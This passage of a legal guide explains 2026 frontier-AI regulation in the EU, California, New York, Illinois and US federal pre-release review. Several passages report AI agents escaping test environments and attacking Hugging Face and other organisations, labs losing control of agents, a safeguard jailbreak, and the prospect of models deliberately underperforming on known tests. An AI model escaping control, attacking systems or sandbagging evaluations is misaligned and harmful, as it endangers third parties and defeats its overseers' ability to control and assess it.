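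The model report gives the AI Office the results and the reasons for releasing the model. It should also state the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, for instance if users found a reliable way around the safeguards. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version by the day of release. The AI Office doesn't license models, so the provider can release the model without waiting for a reply.

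Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. Like the provider's own testers, they need enough time, computing power and access. Depending on the risk, access can include the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards, since testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous request. The Code suggests that 20 business days may be enough for most evaluations.

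A provider can skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip it if an early search found no qualified evaluator, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception could become a loophole, because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks at this level and a provider has some influence over how hard it searches for one.

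The provider sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover at least company insiders, outside criminals and other non-state groups, and it should become more demanding as the model becomes more capable. Protection continues until the provider deletes or publishes the weights. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

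### Signing the Code, or not

The list of signatories published in August 2025 (European Commission, 2025) included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which signed the full Code. It included none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign the Code and has to show compliance with every duty by other means.

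The Commission assesses these other means, which the Act calls "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with the Code's and explains the differences. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. A company that refuses to sign may therefore still work through most of the Code.

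Under Article 53, a provider can rely on the Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, but signing it doesn't guarantee that the provider complies. Only harmonised European standards create a legal presumption of compliance. Signing still helps in practice because the AI Office already knows what to look for, and the Commission takes a provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

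### What the 2026 amendments changed

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change the duties in Article 53. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but did not affect the start of enforcement for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

The changes matter more to a developer that also sells a chatbot or another system built on its own model. The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of most such systems and clarified the Office's powers to inspect companies remotely and on site, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Office also receives serious-incident reports for these systems and can recover its costs when it establishes a violation.

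Two further changes took effect on 2 December 2026. Generative systems that were on the market before August must now mark their output in machine-readable form. The Act now also bans systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to general systems that lack reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible, so a developer of an ordinary image generator should check its filters.

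Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time applies to each model separately, so a developer that released one model in June 2025 and a newly trained successor that October has until 2027 for the older model but has had duties for the newer one since its release. The Commission does not expect providers to retrain old models. If they can no longer reconstruct where the training data came from, they can explain the gap in the summary.

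### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, and also for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. A provider with a safe model can therefore still be fined for handling a request carelessly.

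The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure when evaluating it, at any level available to the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot record what the testers do. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it checks their business ties to AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

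In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a prima facie finding of a violation and a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. In the ordinary procedure, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. Three weeks is little time to contest a technical case about a model's behaviour, so a provider that has kept orderly test records has an advantage.

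### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. They went to more than 30 providers, according to an Agence Europe report that Soares cites, and covered how the companies secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. In its requests, the Office assumed that providers had used the preceding year to classify their models, prepare documents and appoint a representative.

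Incidents that summer were a more serious test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Soares writes that OpenAI also failed to file a required report about an incident in May involving RubyGems, a software package repository.

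In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. It asked about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

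It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, and both the Hugging Face and Claude incidents happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing on the market, so it is hard to settle how it applies to unreleased models. But the Commission says the risk duties apply from the start of the main pre-training run until the model is retired.

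Article 55 partly supports the Commission, because it expressly covers risks that stem from development. But the duty falls on providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market. The Commission's case is therefore strongest for a model that was already on the EU market when the test took place, or that the developer released there afterwards. A developer that never releases the model has a much better argument that it was only doing research.

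### Can a small office check the companies' work?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its new powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, about one for each provider that received a request in August. A thorough evaluation of one frontier model can occupy a whole team for weeks. Outside experts can add capacity, but the Commission has to find people who are qualified and independent of the companies.

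Critics also object that the Office depends on the companies' own standards. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the Code leaves providers to decide much of what counts as relevant or as an adequate justification. In OpenAI's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused dangerous tasks. A refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task, so OpenAI counted refusals as successes. This is cautious, but another company could count the same refusals as failures and report a less capable model. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points where providers make such judgements, so that the Office could compare them across companies. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers report about their compute and evaluation results.

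The European Commission prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers to improve how they assess and reduce risks. It keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This approach has practical merits, since engineers may explain a weak test more openly in a meeting than in a legal reply, and a small office can't formally investigate every model.

But dialogue depends on what companies choose to disclose, a weakness that became clear in 2026. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Office has since opened a complaint tool for the public, a reporting channel for companies that build on the models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which give it sources other than the providers.

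More staff would help the Office check whether a company's reported results are true, but would not be enough to settle whether its risk levels are appropriate. The Commission has the authority to reject those levels because the duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the Act, not from the provider's framework. To do so convincingly, it needs its own test results and a public explanation of what it considers too risky. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not yet fined a GPAI provider or ordered one to withdraw a model.

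## Complying with the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

If the developer of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples counts as large, nearly every duty in the three state laws applies to it. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its wording. A developer can start from the California text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, and add what the other two states require from January 2027.

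### What counts as catastrophic risk

SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of the model, will materially contribute to a very large harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also happen in one of these ways:

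- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the harm must come from one incident, 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each would not qualify, even though the losses total $2 billion. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage either. The cyberattack route covers only attacks that the model conducts by itself, so it excludes an attack on a power grid in which criminals direct the model step by step, however much the model helped.

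The definition also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A company testing for biological risk therefore needs to know both what the model can explain and what a person could learn without AI.

### How a published promise becomes binding

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached them and chooses safeguards. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

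SB 53 requires the company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the company's promises become legal duties. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

Suppose a framework says that the company will not release a model that can find new software flaws on its own until an outside team has tested the safeguards. If the company skips that test, SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. Without the law, skipping the test would mainly have hurt the company's reputation. If the company then writes in its release report that it followed the framework, it has probably committed a second violation, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The law allows a defence for false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable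 at the time, but not for breaking the framework itself.

The company can still lower its standards if it does so publicly. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company could therefore weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the published version still bound the company at the time of release, but the statute doesn't settle the point.

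SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The start-up with $200 million in revenue has to publish a basic report and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no civil penalty if it breaks these rules.

### Reports at release and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Companies that already publish a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, can include all of this there.

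To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a company can send the model to outside testers before publishing anything. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides what counts.

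Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models that may never be released to the public. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The duty is only to summarise assessments, and the statute lets each company set in its framework how often it makes them.

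These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, as are reports of safety incidents. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. Outsiders therefore do not yet have an official overview of what companies reported in the law's first year.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to deal with the problem, but the list of protected recipients does not include journalists. Employees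 must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they are protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

The employee rules cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with less compute than a frontier model. The rules therefore protect an engineer who finds that a small biology model can help someone make a weapon, even though the company does not have to produce a transparency report for that model.

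Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer who is the subject of it.

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that the report contributed to a dismissal or other penalty. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Staff outside the risk team do not get these rights, but California's general whistleblower law protects them when they report violations.

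### What New York and Illinois add

New York's law was originally stricter than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, the amendments removed a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the requirement for a yearly outside audit, and the section on whistleblowers. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

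Illinois brought back the audit in the law Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The table compares the current texts, using the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

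| Point | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics | California's wording, from January 2028 |
| Disclosure statement to the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Fee | None | A share of the regulator's costs | A share of the regulator's costs |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
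| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The disclosure statement is the most urgent item for a large developer in December 2026. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois both require it before a company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. The developer must give its name, its offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years, so a company with many rounds of investors may need time to compile the list. The penalty for filing late is $1,000 a day in each state, so a company that misses both filings by 60 days could owe $120,000 on top of the unpaid fees.

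The phrase "in detail" in New York's law may require a longer framework than California requires. A company will probably publish one document for all three states, written to New York's standard, but California can then enforce every added detail as a commitment. New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write rules and consider further reporting and publication requirements. Cooley notes that California's law gives its agency no similar power.

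In Illinois, the later start date applies only to the framework and the audit, not to the transparency report. The summaries in that report must be machine-readable.

### The Illinois audit

A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

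The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act, but the company may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The audit report describes whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

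The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own procedures. Suppose a framework calls for stricter safeguards if a model scores above 80 on a test of biological knowledge. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test, recorded a score of 72 and released the model as planned. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 80 was a sensible limit or whether the test measured the danger well.

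Even so, a procedural audit could catch a good deal, because the auditor can check whether the company follows its framework, while outsiders can only read it. The audit's weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who will usually hope to be rehired the next year.

### Compared with the EU Code

| Point | State laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | On the company's website, with permitted redactions | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary only where managing the risk requires one |
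| Report on a new model | Public summary of risk assessments and results | Detailed report to the AI Office; a public summary on the same condition |
| Decision to release | The company follows its own published process | The company must find the risks acceptable, or else hold back or restrict the model |
| Risks | Weapons, autonomous attacks and crimes, and evasion of control, above the thresholds for harm | Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus other systemic risks |
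| Outside checks | The company reports how far it used evaluators; Illinois adds an audit of procedure | Independent evaluators normally test the model itself |
| Security of weights | The company describes its practices and must follow them | Protection against insiders and non-state attackers at least |

Companies disclose more to the public under the state laws and more to the regulator under the Code. The public can read the framework that a company publishes for California but may never see the fuller one it files with the AI Office in Brussels. The AI Office also receives a detailed justification for each release, which none of the American regulators gets.

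The difference over acceptable risk is smaller than it looks, because companies also set their own risk levels under the Code. However, the Commission can reject those levels, so a company that faithfully applies a lax framework meets California's duty to follow it but could still breach the EU Act.

Manipulation is the clearest gap in the state frontier laws' coverage. If tests show that a model is unusually good at changing voters' minds with false claims, a signatory of the Code has to assess that risk and reduce it if necessary, but the state laws do not require the company to do anything about it. The Code's category of cyber offence is also broader because it includes models that help human attackers.

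Penalties differ even more. From 2028, a repeated failure to follow a framework could cost a company up to $7 million if all three states sued, with $1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.035% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%.

### How companies fall short

A company can unintentionally promise more in its framework than its staff do. A policy team might write that "every model" will go through outside biological testing. Eight months later, engineers release a faster version of an existing model, and nobody books the test. The company has broken its framework, and amending it later would not undo the breach. The company would have done better to assign each promise to an owner, add it to the release checklist, and leave out any promise that no one could keep.

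Companies are most likely to miss a transparency report when they do not think of what they are doing as a release. If a company gives 30 paying customers early access to a model and they use it for their daily work, the exception for evaluation is unlikely to apply, even if the company calls the programme a "preview". Companies may also miss a report after a large update, because months of extra reinforcement learning may count as a substantial modification under their own criteria, regardless of the version number.

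A company can redact text only where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Suppose testers bypassed a model's safeguards in 40 of 100 attempts. The company could reasonably withhold the prompts they used, since publishing them would help attackers. It would have trouble justifying redacting the 40% figure as a trade secret, and in Illinois the auditor will see the unredacted page.

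### Enforcement in 2026

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a private watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but the group's allegation is not a finding by the state.

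California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened the state's own investigation after the July break-in at Hugging Face and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the complaint, he alleges that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, and he calls the company's safety promises deceptive. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem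 every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

Xinhua's account of the suit mentions two legal grounds, California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

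The older laws give the state a wider range of remedies. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek only monetary penalties, whereas this suit asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it improperly obtained and give up profits. But the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53.

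The facts also fit SB 53 imperfectly. Hugging Face said that the attackers accessed five customer datasets, which is far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the rules on misleading statements and on following a framework do not require actual harm, so they would be the more natural basis for a claim.

### Do these laws lock in weak standards?

SB 53 drew criticism as soon as Governor Newsom signed it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law sets a low bar because it only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

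The law may encourage vague plans, because an exact promise is easier to break. A cautious lawyer therefore has a reason to replace "we will test for 20 days" with "we will test as appropriate".

A low standard can also spread. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. When New York aligned its law with California's, it dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, a stricter rule that its governor had already signed. This is the best evidence for the critics. Illinois is evidence against them, since it started from the same text and added an audit.

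Defenders of transparency laws reply that publication produces evidence and legal liability, even if the initial standards are weak. A watchdog can only accuse a company of breaking its safety framework if it can read the framework. SB 53 also leaves companies' duties under other laws intact, so a framework could matter in a lawsuit over actual harm. A company that has described a danger in its own framework will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. Foreseeability is already part of the OpenAI dispute, in which Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

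This reply is convincing about liability but less so about evidence. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The OpenAI case largely supports this prediction. If the complaint is right, the public learned of 27 incidents from the company, and the state learned of more than 50 others only by investigating. Published documents gave the state promises to hold OpenAI to, but the state still needed its investigative powers to find out what had happened. Routine inspection and rules on what a safe release requires would help.

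Bonta now wants to go beyond disclosure. He and a state senator have introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

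## Handling US federal review before release

The state laws let developers decide whether to release a model, and no federal statute requires them to show it to the government first. But in June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and OpenAI limited a launch at the government's request. Developers of very capable closed models now have to plan for a federal review, even though it is officially voluntary.

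### What the executive order provides

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the official text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Much of it concerns defending government networks and infrastructure against cyberattacks, but Section 3 deals with new models.

The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. They share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see how its model scored. The order does not mention training compute. The trillion-parameter model from the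 earlier examples could fall outside the category if it is poor at hacking, while a much smaller model distilled from it could fall inside.

The same section provides for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

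The 30 days come before the release to the other trusted partners, not before the public launch. A developer that wants to launch on 1 March and give partners the model two weeks earlier, on 15 February, would need a full government review to begin by 16 January. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that the review period was 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

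Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3, and the order expressly preserves departments' powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no right to enforce it in court, so a developer that thinks officials are treating the review as compulsory cannot sue under section 3(c).

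The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Participating companies may get closer help with security, but they may also face probing questions about their model's architecture, training data and test results. The government systems that hold the answers could attract attackers.

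### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on time but have not published it. It is a seven-page document dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended or heard about White House briefings on 4 August.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding open models. During the review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and calls for a high-security environment with detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit near-final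 versions.

Testing a nearly finished model gives more realistic results, but it leaves the developer little time to fix what the testers find. A schedule that allows exactly 30 days for the review therefore includes no extra time for fixes.

The White House planned to show the details of its AI framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. Smaller firms are at a disadvantage. Some people in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not opt in because they knew too little about the process. A small developer can still ask whether its model is covered, but it can't easily judge what it would be agreeing to.

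The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold but not the framework. A White House official still defended keeping the framework private, telling Axios that the government had no duty to "broadcast" everything unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to keep the benchmark secret but none to hide how the programme works. Chilson's distinction is sound, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, but knowing how long officials have to reply or who hears a complaint would not help it cheat.

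The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, citing national security, commercial confidentiality and other grounds. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

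Bot Mutiny reports that 28 of the 30 records on the government's list of withheld records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September. The messages identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Officials drew the names from confidential customer lists they had received. It seems, then, that a developer submits its proposed customers and officials reply with the ones they accept. Officials were already doing this five weeks before the framework was finished.

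### From the Anthropic order to GPT-5.6

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals anywhere, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with stronger safeguards than Mythos 5.

Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours, although the order did not bar American citizens from using them. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also applied to people such as a French engineer in Boston on a temporary visa.

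The two sides disagree about what prompted the order, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two rival explanations. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and the other is its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude.

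Commerce eased the order on 26 June. Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees, or to give access to its own foreign staff. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Chatham House notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but that the EU lost it days later.

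OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI saying it was acting at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news" in a post. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

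### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which control the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for particular transactions, without public consultation. The bureau has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concern specific customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls a ban on all foreign nationals unprecedented.

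The regulations also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in its own office, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. These rules fit model weights fairly well, because a foreign employee who handles the weights receives the technology, and copying them to a server in Paris sends it abroad.

An ordinary user receives only answers to prompts, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release". In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

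The essay also argues from an analogy with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which a computer runs. Sharing object code with a foreigner is not a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, letting a foreigner query a model should not count as a deemed export just because the answers could help someone copy the model.

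The letter's legal references add to the doubt. One provision it cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

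The government's best argument is that some of the model's answers could be controlled exports. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of what a model writes, such as help with software for cyberattacks. An engineer who emailed the same instructions to a foreign customer might well need a licence. If Fable's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, cutting off foreign users was a way to prevent the export.

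The government can also cite distillation, which could give a foreign company much of a model's ability without access to the weights. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek of extracting capabilities this way. The letter also cited a second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

These arguments support a narrower order than the one Commerce issued. Dangerous answers justify a ban on all foreign use only if a model's safeguards often fail, which Anthropic disputed. The letter also named the models rather than particular kinds of output. Distillation takes a very large number of queries, so Commerce could have asked for limits on heavy users instead. On the public record, the government seems to have firm power over weights, but its power over every foreigner's use of a hosted model looks doubtful.

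A court may never decide the question. A company sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the order a week later. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A developer that receives such a letter will almost certainly comply before challenging it, because deliberately breaking export controls is a crime.

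### Preparing for a review or an order

A developer can legally decline the voluntary review, but after June 2026 that would be risky for a model that is clearly strong at hacking. It makes more sense to ask during training whether the model is covered, submit the list of early customers in good time and leave a few spare weeks before launch. The developer should also tell the testers about any later change that could affect the model's cyber abilities, since clearance for one version may not carry over to a stronger one.

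Given Anthropic's trouble with nationality, developers could also ask business customers in advance to confirm where they are incorporated and who their users are. A developer with this information could keep serving American companies under a similar order, and would be ready for partial relief like the kind Commerce granted to named organisations on 26 June. Asking millions of consumers for their passports, by contrast, would be costly and intrusive.

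The developer should also know which of its safety engineers are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein warns that an order covering model weights could bar some of the people needed to fix the problem that prompted it. US citizens should be able to take over those engineers' work at short notice.

Foreign customers also have to plan for interruption. Froman writes that they must choose between American models they could lose access to at any time and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, that are slightly less advanced. A developer can reduce this worry by keeping an older model available as a substitute, as long as the order does not cover that model.

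### The White House Accord

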